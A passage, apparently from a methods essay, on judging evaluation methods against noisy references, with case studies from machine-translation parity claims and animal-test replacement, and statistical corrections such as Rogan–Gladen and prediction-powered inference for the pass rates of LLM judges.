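The machine's small lead on sentence accuracy was not significant, but the human's lead was significant in the other three rows. Leaving out ties, the share who preferred the human translation for accuracy rose from 46% for sentences to 58% for articles. The increase is about two and a half standard errors if the choices are independent, so it is probably not chance. Some mistakes can be seen only when reading the whole article. In one article, the machine gave the same app three names, "Twitter Move Car", "WeChat mobile" and "WeChat Move", each of which might look acceptable alone.

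The professional translators often disagreed about individual items, with kappas between 0.13 and 0.32. Their choices still showed a clear preference overall because much of the noise averaged out over many items.

Another problem was that half of the Chinese test sentences were themselves translations from English. Translated text tends to be simpler, which makes it easier for a machine to translate. *Attaining the Unattainable?*, also from 2018, looks only at the sentences originally written in Chinese and reports that the human translations were significantly better than the machine's, even according to Microsoft's own ratings.

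The result also depended on which human translation the machine was compared with. Läubli, Castilho and colleagues (2020), in *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human–Machine Parity in Language Translation*, ordered a second professional translation from another company, which edited it heavily to read well. When translators judged whole articles for accuracy, they preferred the first human translation to the second by 64% to 27%. They preferred the second to the machine translation by 50% to 41%, which was not a significant difference. Whether a developer can claim parity could therefore depend on which company produced the human translation.

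One of the researchers, a native speaker of both languages, also looked for errors in 150 sentences without knowing who had translated them. The first human translation had at least one error in 81 sentences, the second in 103 and the machine translation in 118. This supports the view that the machine was worse, but it also shows that a professional translation can have errors in more than half of its sentences.

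WMT produced further claims in 2019, with original source texts and some context for the raters. *Reassessing Claims of Human Parity and Super-Human Performance in Machine Translation* (Toral, 2020) re-examined three of these claims with 14 raters and just over 300 sentences per language pair. The table shows the professional translators' choices, without ties.

| Translation direction and claim at WMT | Preferred the human translation | Toral's verdict |
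|---|---|---|
| English to German: better than human | 222 of 432 (51%) | Parity, but not better than human |
| English to Russian: parity | 499 of 905 (55%) | No parity |
| German to English: parity | 255 of 529 (48%) with one human translation, 325 of 544 (60%) with another | Parity only with the weaker human translation |

The surviving claim for English to German rests on the same weak rule as Microsoft's. Even if all the choices are independent, the 95% interval for the 51% runs from about 47% to 56%, which includes the 55% that was enough to refute the claim for Russian, where there were twice as many choices. Toral's data therefore do not show whether the German system was as good as a person or worse.

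The critics also expected a particular result. Läubli and colleagues stated in 2018 that they assumed professional translation was still better and wanted to see which evaluation methods could detect the difference. Someone who tries enough designs will eventually find one that favours people, but there were good independent reasons to have professional translators rate whole articles. Readers normally see whole articles, and professional translators are better at noticing errors. WMT's own results point the same way. In 2018, raters scored an English-to-Czech system above the human translation, but in 2019, with original texts and more context, raters scored the human translation significantly above the same system.

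People still disagree about whose judgement should count. In Toral's German-to-English test, the one rater who was not a translator preferred the machine translation to the better human translation by 66% to 19%. Toral asks whether parity as judged by ordinary users might be enough, since most people who use machine translation are not translators. It might be enough for casual reading, but an error in a contract will hurt the reader who can't see it.

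Machine translation has improved a great deal since these studies, which tested systems that translated one sentence at a time. *A comparison of translation performance between DeepL and Supertext* (2025) notes that professional annotators at WMT 2024 ranked one English-to-German system above the human translation, though the difference was not significant. This is a stronger result than crowdworkers' ratings of isolated sentences, but it does not establish that the system and the human translation are equally good.

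Zouhar and colleagues instead collected examples that machines get wrong. Their benchmark has 3,456 of them in 109 languages. For an example to be included, at least eight of ten automatic translations had to fail and the contributor's own translation had to pass. In one example, "The two new nurses share the 100m men's world record", OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro both used a feminine Czech word for the nurses. The benchmark shows that strong systems still make mistakes that a person can avoid, but it can't show whether they translate ordinary text as well as people do.

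The dispute now extends to human raters. *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026) finds that for some languages and subjects, language models agree with human raters of translations more closely than the raters agree with each other. The researchers decline to conclude that models can replace the raters, because the raters' reliability is weak. They are right to be cautious, since a model can more easily exceed the agreement among raters when that agreement is low.

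### Replacing animal tests

In toxicology, regulators often require a new approach methodology (a non-animal method such as a cell culture or a computer model) to be "equivalent or better" than the animal test it would replace. Karmaus and colleagues list several possible meanings of "better", including less variable results and closer relevance to people. They don't give a margin for "equivalent", although the burden of proof on a new method depends heavily on that margin.

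A review of 27 publications that had compared repeated animal studies of the same chemicals found that results rarely matched more than 75% of the time. When repeated, two tests for hormonal effects, for example, gave the same yes/no result in 72% and 74% of cases.

In the Draize test, researchers put a substance in a rabbit's eye and assign the substance to a hazard category. The table shows how often a chemical that one study had put in a given category was put there again.

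| Category | Analysis with four categories | First analysis with 2A and 2B merged | Second analysis with 2A and 2B merged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: serious damage | 73% | 62.5% | 92.8% |
| 2A: irritation | 33% | 71.4% (2A or 2B) | 88.2% (2A or 2B) |
| 2B: mild irritation | 16% | | |
| No classification | 94% | 90% | 99.9% |

When a chemical caused mild irritation (category 2B) in one study, it fell in the same category in another study only 16% of the time. A new method that disagrees with a single 2B result is therefore doing no worse than a second rabbit study usually does. The 16% is below the 25% that Karmaus and colleagues give for random assignment to four categories, but that comparison is valid only if the categories are equally common.

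Merging the two middle categories raises the match rate, partly because disagreements between those two no longer count. It also loses the distinction between mild and stronger irritation. The size of the improvement is uncertain because the merged figures come from different analyses. The match rate for category 1, which the merger does not affect, ranges from 62.5% to 92.8%, so the choice of data and method also affects the match rate.

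These differences are also not all pure noise. Official guidelines allow some flexibility, so the reviewed studies sometimes used different strains of animal or different liquids to deliver the chemical. Exact repetitions might match more often. Karmaus and colleagues also found too little information to tell whether newer studies are more consistent than older ones.

They say most animal guideline tests came into use through historical precedent, without a validation process. If so, the unfair-burden argument applies to toxicology more than to most fields. But their only source is a 2023 conference poster by one of their co-authors, which is weak support for a claim about a whole field's history.

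Some of the burden of proof on new methods comes from legal criteria rather than noise. Schmeisser and colleagues explain that the legal criteria for classifying chemicals refer to data from people or from accepted test methods, mostly animal tests. For complex effects such as cancer or damage from repeated exposure, a company would have to show that a set of cell tests provides information comparable to that from a whole animal. They consider this virtually impossible under the current criteria, however accurate the cell tests are.

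### Can a new method beat a repeated animal study?

Karmaus and colleagues conclude that nobody can expect new methods to be more precise than a repeated animal study. Lee, Corley and colleagues (2022), in *Advancing New Approach Methodologies (NAMs) for Tobacco Harm Reduction*, call it unrealistic to expect a new method to agree with an animal test more closely than repeats of that test agree with each other. The two papers share a co-author, so they are not independent support, and Lee and colleagues were reporting on a symposium at a tobacco-industry conference.

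This is a sensible limit on what regulators can fairly demand, but it is too strong as a statement of what is possible, because a new method can agree with a test more often than a repetition of that test does. If two runs of a yes/no animal test agree 74.5% of the time, close to the figures for the hormone tests, a perfect new method could agree with either run between 74.5% and 85% of the time, depending on how the errors are spread across chemicals.

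The ceiling is near the bottom of that range if most of the disagreements concern borderline chemicals. The eye and skin tests tend to fit this pattern, because their results are most consistent for harmless or severely harmful chemicals and least consistent for those in between. So Karmaus and colleagues may be nearly right about agreement for such tests, though not for the reason they give.

They are wrong if "precision" means the new method's own consistency. A cell test can easily give more consistent results than an animal study, and they mention that new methods often include many more repetitions and tighter controls.

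A new method can also be more accurate than the animal test, and comparing both with a better reference can show this. Skin allergy is one of the few areas with good human data. Lee and colleagues report that combinations of non-animal methods predicted the human results better than the animal tests did, and were at least as reproducible. If regulators had compared the combinations only with the animal tests, they would have counted some of that improvement as error.

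Karmaus and colleagues also warn against treating variability as a lack of validity. They are right that a noisy test can still be informative, especially when toxicologists can combine several studies. But noise limits what one study can predict, including effects on people. A single 2B result is a poor basis for any decision that depends on the irritation being mild. Karmaus and colleagues accept that toxicologists should treat such variability as uncertainty in their conclusions.

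Even perfectly consistent results from repeated rat studies would not show whether a chemical causes cancer in people. In the reviewed studies, results for rats and mice agreed in only 36% to 74% of cases, and people might respond like rats, like mice or like neither.

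## Ways to validate a method without relying on one noisy reference

When a candidate method and its reference disagree, researchers can often find out which is wrong by re-examining the disputed items or running both methods on items with known answers.

### Reviewing disagreements

In a blind review, experts examine the disputed items without knowing which verdict came from the candidate and which from the reference. If they knew that one verdict came from a machine, they might lean towards the other.

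Reviewing only the items on which the candidate method and the reference disagree makes both look too accurate, because it misses the errors they share. Suppose each is right on 900 of 1,000 yes/no items, and they share half their errors. Both are wrong on the same 50 items, and each alone is wrong on another 50, so they disagree on 100. A perfect review of those 100 items finds that the candidate is wrong on 50. Researchers who take those 50 to be all its errors will estimate its accuracy at 95% instead of 90%, and they will overestimate the reference's accuracy by the same amount.

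To find the shared errors, reviewers also need to check a random sample of the 900 agreements. In a sample of 150, they should find about eight items that both methods got wrong. That rate implies about 48 shared errors among the 900, which puts the candidate's accuracy at 90.2%, with a standard error of about 1.7 points. A sample with no errors would be encouraging but not conclusive, because if 2% of the agreements were wrong, a sample of 150 would still contain none of them about 5% of the time.

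Researchers who only want to know which of two methods is more accurate can skip the items where the methods agree. When both give the same answer to a yes/no item, they are both right or both wrong, so the item doesn't affect which method is more accurate.

The reviewers also make mistakes. If the candidate is right on 80 of the 100 disputed items and reviewers are right 90% of the time, they will agree with it on about 74, which understates its lead over the reference. Reviewer mistakes matter more among the 900 agreements, where real errors are rare. If 50 of the agreements are wrong, the same reviewers would flag about 130, and only 45 of those would be real errors. The flagged items therefore need a second, more careful review. Reviewers with the same training as the original raters may also repeat their systematic errors, which blinding will not reveal.

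If reviewers check the most suspicious items first, the final estimate has to account for how those items were chosen. Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, simulated reviews of GPT-5.5's answers to MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark. They grouped the answers by the model's stated confidence, sampled randomly within each group, and weighted each group's result by its size. With 200 reviewed answers, the typical error in the model's estimated accuracy was 2.46 percentage points when larger groups received proportionally more reviews, and 4.56 points when every group received the same number. Random sampling that ignored confidence would be expected to give an error of about 2.8 points. The models' stated confidence was often badly wrong as a probability, but the method works as long as it separates better answers from worse ones.

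### Tests with known answers

Evaluators can also build items for which they know the right verdict. MECAT, a benchmark of audio understanding, tested its scoring method on right, vague and wrong descriptions. A sound method should score the right ones highest and the wrong ones lowest, and checking this requires no ratings. Evaluators can also add a fault to a correct answer and see whether a judge detects it, as Zhu did with answers that had known omissions. To test a whole benchmark, they can weaken a model, for instance by removing a tool it needs, and check that its score falls.

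Suppose a system gets 80% of 1,000 tasks right, and evaluators replace 100 randomly chosen answers with wrong ones. The true pass rate falls to 72%. A judge that passes 90% of correct answers and 20% of wrong ones would score the original system at 76% and the weakened one at 70.4%. It detects the change but measures the eight-point drop as 5.6 points. It would understate real differences between systems in the same proportion.

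Known answers can also show that a judge passes too many wrong answers. Choi and colleagues had eight models judge one another's multiple-choice answers and compared the verdicts with the answer keys. Claude Sonnet 5 judged GPT-5.5's MMLU-Pro answers correctly 84% of the time, but a judge that passed every answer would have been right 80.5% of the time, because GPT-5.5 answered that share of the questions correctly. On MMMU-Pro, which includes images, GPT-5.5 as a judge passed 84.4% of correct answers but also 40.2% of wrong ones.

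The main weakness of planted faults is that they may be easier to spot than natural ones. A judge that catches an invented date may still miss a subtle gap in an argument. Ranking right, vague and wrong descriptions is also an easy test, since a method can pass it and still be unable to separate two good descriptions. The "known" answers also have to be right, and the audits of SWE-bench Verified and FrontierMath show that this is hard to guarantee.

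### Predicting an outcome

If the new method and the reference both predict an outcome, researchers can wait for the outcome and check both against it. Suppose a judge model and human reviewers each predict which of 1,000 software changes will cause a fault within three months. The judge is right on 780 changes and the reviewers on 740. They disagree on 160, of which the judge is right on 100 and the reviewers on 60. That difference is about 3.2 standard errors, so the judge is probably the better predictor.

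Heineman and colleagues judged benchmarks by whether small models' scores predicted which training dataset would be better for larger models. This gives developers a practical reason to prefer one benchmark to another, whether or not the two agree. But the larger models' results came from the same benchmarks, so a faulty question could affect both the prediction and the outcome. Results from actual use of the models would be more independent.

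Outcomes can be noisy as well. Some software faults go unnoticed, which lowers the measured accuracy of both the judge and the reviewers. It is worse when one method influences the outcome. If engineers look harder at the changes that reviewers flagged, they will find more faults in them, and the reviewers will seem more accurate than they are. If the company never releases the changes that reviewers reject, nobody will learn whether the judge was right to pass them.

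### Correcting a judge's pass rate

A judge that makes mistakes can still give an accurate pass rate if researchers know how often it makes each kind. Its sensitivity is the share of correct answers that it passes, and its specificity is the share of incorrect answers that it fails. Its pass rate includes the correct answers it rightly passes and the incorrect ones it wrongly passes:

judge's pass rate = sensitivity × true pass rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true pass rate)

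Solving for the true pass rate gives the Rogan–Gladen formula, published in 1978 for medical screening tests:

true pass rate = (judge's pass rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

If a system's true pass rate is 80%, a judge with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.80 passes 76% of its outputs (0.90 × 0.80 + 0.20 × 0.20 = 0.76). Applying the formula to that 76% gives the true rate of 80%, since (0.76 + 0.80 − 1) ÷ (0.90 + 0.80 − 1) = 0.56 ÷ 0.70 = 0.80.

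Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend this correction with a confidence interval that accounts for the uncertainty in sensitivity and specificity. They tested it on Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two answers. With GPT-4.1-mini as the judge, the uncorrected win rates were biased for all six models, and the correction reduced the bias for each. The intervals were wide, at 18 to 27 percentage points.

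The correction loses precision because dividing by 0.70 enlarges every error. If researchers estimate the example judge's sensitivity and specificity from 100 correct and 100 incorrect answers, the 95% interval for the system's pass rate is about ±7 points, even with unlimited judge verdicts. If people graded 200 of the system's answers instead, the interval would be about ±5.5 points, so using the judge makes the estimate less precise.

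Lee and colleagues worked out how accurate the judge must be to be worth using. If it is equally accurate on correct and incorrect answers, it must be right at least 85% of the time when the system's true pass rate is 50%, and at least 89% when the pass rate is 80%. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena met this requirement, though GPT-4.1-mini did on AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark.

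Choi and colleagues found much the same. On MMLU-Pro, only six of 56 pairings of a judge with an evaluated model needed fewer human labels than direct grading, and on MMMU-Pro none did. The best pairing, GPT-5.5 judging Llama-3.1-8B, needed about 31% fewer. After adding the cost of running the judge, each of the six saved money only if a human label cost more than a certain amount, which ranged from about $0.09 to $21.55 depending on the pairing. These figures are optimistic because they assume that researchers can collect the ideal mix of correct and incorrect answers without first paying people to identify which are which.

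### When the judge's error rates change

The formula also assumes that the judge's error rates are the same on the new system's answers as on the answers used to measure those rates. This assumption can fail badly for AI agents, which solve tasks through a series of actions. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2027) cites, but did not rerun, an analysis of web agents in which one judge's sensitivity was 0.84 on the shortest third of attempts and 0.18 on the longest third.

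Suppose the example judge's sensitivity drops to 0.70 for an agent that works in long sequences. The agent truly succeeds on 80% of tasks, but the judge passes only 60%, which the formula adjusts to 57%. Another agent truly succeeds on 60% of tasks, and the formula estimates its score correctly because it works in short sequences. The worse agent therefore ranks higher, at 60% against 57%.

In a partly simulated comparison of four agents, Ameur and colleagues gave the correction ideal estimates of the judge's average error rates. It was still wrong by up to 24.5 points and never ranked all four agents correctly in 250 repetitions. When they also had experts check a random sample of each agent's attempts, the largest bias was below 0.3 points.

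### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference makes use of such a sample without estimating sensitivity or specificity. The judge grades every answer, people grade a random subset, and the average difference between them on the subset corrects the judge's overall score:

estimate = judge's pass rate on all answers + average of (human label − judge's verdict) on the subset

Suppose the example judge passes 76% of 10,000 answers. People grade 300 of these and pass 240, while the judge passes 228 of the same 300. The correction is (240 − 228) ÷ 300, or four percentage points, so the estimated pass rate is 80%. This estimate is right on average whatever causes the judge's errors, as long as the human labels are correct and the 300 answers are a random sample of those the researchers want to score.

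A newer version, PPI++, gives the judge less weight when its verdicts are less informative. The table shows how many human labels each method needs to reach a standard error of two points in the running example, assuming judge verdicts are unlimited and people grade a random sample.

| Method | Human labels needed |
|---|---|
| Human grading alone | 400 |
| Rogan–Gladen | about 530 |
| Basic prediction-powered inference | about 300 |
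| Prediction-powered inference with the best weight | about 230 |

Rogan–Gladen does worse because it uses the human labels only to estimate the judge's error rates. It doesn't use the fact that people passed 80% of the answers in the sample, which is direct evidence about the system.

However, Rogan–Gladen can reuse labels from an earlier set with a different share of correct answers, which prediction-powered inference can't. Suppose half the answers in the earlier set were correct. The example judge would have passed 55% of them, so the prediction-powered correction would be minus five points. Applied to the new system's 76%, this gives 71%, while Rogan–Gladen still gives the correct 80%. Lee and colleagues confirmed this advantage in simulations. It holds only if the judge's error rates stay the same, and Ameur and colleagues' agents show that they may not.

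Ameur and colleagues let some answers have a higher chance than others of being chosen for the reviewed subset, as long as every answer has a known chance above zero. A reviewed answer that had a 10% chance then counts ten times in the correction. Researchers who check the results as they come in and stop when the result looks clear also need intervals designed for repeated checking. In 200 simulated reviews with a check after every attempt, ordinary 95% intervals contained the true value at every check in only 53.5% of reviews. Intervals designed for repeated checking did so in 99.5%, though they were wider.

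### The limit on label savings

The share of human labels a judge can save is at most the square of the correlation between its verdicts and the true labels. Reaching that limit takes unlimited judge verdicts and the best weight. In the example the correlation is 0.66, so the judge can save at most 43% of the labels.

*Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, ICLR 2025) proves more generally that if the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, no correction method can cut the number of true labels needed by more than half.

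For example, suppose a model answers 90 of 100 questions correctly, and the judge's verdicts are also right on 90. The saving is largest, at 44%, when all ten of the judge's errors are correct answers that it fails. It drops to 20% if the judge fails five correct answers and passes five wrong ones. A judge that passes every answer is also right on 90 but saves nothing.

The limit matters most for the strongest models, because evaluators may not have a more accurate model to judge them. Halving the cost of expert grading is still useful, but a developer who claims that a model judge has replaced nearly all of the experts' work is probably accepting some bias.

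### Testing whether a failure rate is low enough

Evaluators sometimes need to know only whether a system fails rarely enough for release. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) presents a test for this that allows for the judge's errors. Evaluators use a small set of human labels to estimate how often the judge flags real failures and how often it flags good responses. From these two rates, they calculate how often the judge would flag responses from a system exactly at the acceptable failure rate. They then lower this threshold to allow for sampling error and for uncertainty in the two estimates. The system passes if the judge flags its responses at a rate below the lowered threshold.

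Suppose the acceptable failure rate is 25% and the judge flags 80% of failures and 10% of good responses. It would flag 27.5% of responses from a system exactly at the limit. If the judge grades 10,000 responses and the human labels cover 25 failures and 75 good responses, the cutoff must fall to about 22.1% flagged to keep the risk of approving a bad system at 5%. A system would then need a true failure rate of about 17% to have an even chance of passing. If people had graded 100 of its responses instead, a failure rate of about 18% would have been enough, so again the judge adds nothing.

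If the evaluators had known the judge's error rates exactly, a system with a 24% failure rate would have had an even chance. Feng and colleagues call this difference the oracle gap. Collecting ten times as many judge verdicts would barely narrow it, because nearly all the uncertainty comes from the 100 human labels.

In their experiments, tests based on prediction-powered inference usually detected safe systems more often than their own method did. Their method has the advantage of showing how the judge goes wrong, which helps evaluators choose a better one. Evaluators have to make that choice on separate data, because picking the judge that looks best on the same 100 labels would raise the risk of approving a bad system. The 5% figure is approximate, and it is less dependable when the labelled set is very small or failures are rare.

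*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) limits the judge's estimated error rates to a plausible range to make better use of a small number of labels. This introduces some bias but reduces variance. The method lowered the average squared error by up to about 9% compared with existing methods, and by up to about 30% when responses were also grouped by the judge's confidence.

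### When the human labels are wrong

Most of these methods treat human labels as the truth.

| Paper | Treatment of human labels |
|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | Correct, with any disagreement already resolved |
| Feng and colleagues | Correct; noisy labels left to future work |
| Shen and colleagues | Correct |
| Ameur and colleagues | Correct; the expert's label defines success |
| Choi and colleagues | Correct in the main analysis; an appendix models human error |

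Errors in the labels can make a correction worse than no correction. Suppose researchers measure the example judge on a balanced set of correct and incorrect answers, and the human labels are independently wrong 10% of the time. Only 90% of the answers labelled correct are correct, so the judge passes 0.9 × 0.90 + 0.1 × 0.20 of them, and its measured sensitivity is 0.83. By the same reasoning, its measured specificity is 0.73. The formula then gives (0.76 + 0.73 − 1) ÷ (0.83 + 0.73 − 1), or 87.5%, which is further from the true 80% than the judge's raw score of 76%.

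Shared errors bias the result the other way. If people still mislabel 10% of the answers, but only ones that the judge also gets wrong, the judge's sensitivity appears to be 1.00 and its specificity 0.90. The formula then returns 73%. Researchers who don't know how the errors are related can't tell whether the corrected figure is too high or too low.

Prediction-powered inference has a simpler problem, because it estimates the pass rate that people would report, including their errors. Suppose 80% of answers are correct, and people pass 90% of the correct answers and 10% of the incorrect ones. They would report a pass rate of 74%, and collecting more labels would make that estimate more precise without bringing it closer to 80%. Choi and colleagues correct for this by applying the Rogan–Gladen formula to the human labels, and (0.74 + 0.90 − 1) ÷ (0.90 + 0.90 − 1) gives 80%. The correction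 requires the human error rates, which researchers can estimate, for instance, from a subset on which a panel of experts has settled the right answers. Choi and colleagues point out that one noisy label per answer is generally not enough to work out the true pass rate.

### Estimating error rates without a trusted label

Latent class models treat every rater, human or machine, as fallible. They assume that each item has a correct label that nobody observes, and they estimate the raters' error rates from the pattern of agreement among them.

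Suppose half the items deserve a pass and three judges make unrelated errors, equally common on good and bad items. The correlation between two judges with accuracies a and b is then (2a − 1) × (2b − 1). If judges A and B correlate at 0.48, A and C at 0.56, and B and C at 0.42, the unknown accuracies of B and C cancel out:

(2 × A's accuracy − 1)² = 0.48 × 0.56 ÷ 0.42 = 0.64

A's accuracy is therefore 90%, and nobody needed to know a single correct answer.

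The result depends heavily on the judges' errors being unrelated. If shared mistakes raised all three correlations by 0.10, the same calculation would put A's accuracy at 93%. We can't check from the data whether the errors are unrelated. Three yes/no verdicts have eight possible combinations, whose frequencies give only seven independent numbers, and the full model needs all seven to estimate its seven unknowns (the true pass rate and each judge's sensitivity and specificity).

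In Ameur and colleagues' simulations, the typical error of a three-judge model rose from 0.9 to 3.4 points as the judges' errors became more correlated. An estimate that included human review of a random 10% of attempts stayed within about one point. They therefore recommend random human review when there is money for it, with the panel of judges as an additional check.

Running one judge several times is a poor substitute for using several judges. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (Zhang and Martinez, 2026) tested seven open-weight models that judged whether answers matched a reference, with ten runs per item. On a dataset with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, the ten runs provided only as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent runs, because each model tended to repeat its mistakes. A standard latent class model counts this consistency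 as accuracy. It underestimated the judges' total error rate in all 42 combinations of model, prompt and dataset, and its 95% intervals for how often a judge accepted wrong answers never contained the value calculated from human labels.

Zhang and Martinez added a term for the correlation between runs, which raised the intervals' coverage to 90% on the balanced dataset. The new model generally needs at least five runs per item, and it can't work if a judge gives the same verdict every time. It also assumes that the judge passes correct answers more often than incorrect ones, because without true labels, a judge that is usually wrong would look like one that is usually right.

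### More items or more ratings per item

All these methods still need human ratings, so researchers have to decide whether to spend them on more items or on more ratings of each item. The answer depends on what they want to estimate. For an average score, with n items and k ratings of each:

standard error = √((true variance + rater error variance ÷ k) ÷ n)

In the earlier essay example, the true scores had a variance of 16 and a rater's errors had a variance of 9. The table shows several ways to allocate 600 ratings. The last column gives the expected gap, in standard errors, between two judges whose true correlations with essay quality are 0.95 and 0.85. The calculation uses Fisher's z and assumes that each judge marks a separate set of essays, each set having 600 human ratings.

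| Essays | Ratings per essay | Standard error of the average score | Gap between the two judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 1 | 0.20 | 2.89 |
| 300 | 2 | 0.26 | 2.97 |
| 200 | 3 | 0.31 | 2.93 |
| 120 | 5 | 0.39 | 2.76 |
| 60 | 10 | 0.53 | 2.35 |

For estimating the average score, one rating per essay is clearly best, since a second rating reduces only the rater's noise. For comparing the judges, one to three ratings per essay work about equally well. Two is a sensible choice because it also lets the researchers estimate how noisy the raters are.

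More ratings per item make sense when the items are expensive. For an average score, the best number of ratings per item is √((rater error variance ÷ true variance) × (cost of an item ÷ cost of a rating)). If an agent's attempt at a task costs $80 and a rating costs $5, the same variances give √(9/16 × 16) = 3 ratings per attempt.

Pass/fail labels need separate treatment because their errors don't cancel out when most answers are good. If the true pass rate is 80% and labels are wrong 10% of the time, 600 answers with one label each give an average result of 74%. Adding answers won't move it closer to 80%. Using the same 600 labels on 200 answers, with a majority vote of three on each, gives an average of 78.3%. The standard error rises from 1.8 to 2.9 points, but the typical total error falls from about 6.3 to 3.4. If experts can settle the correct label for a random subset, it may be cheaper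 to collect single labels for most answers and use the subset to correct them, as prediction-powered inference does for a judge model.
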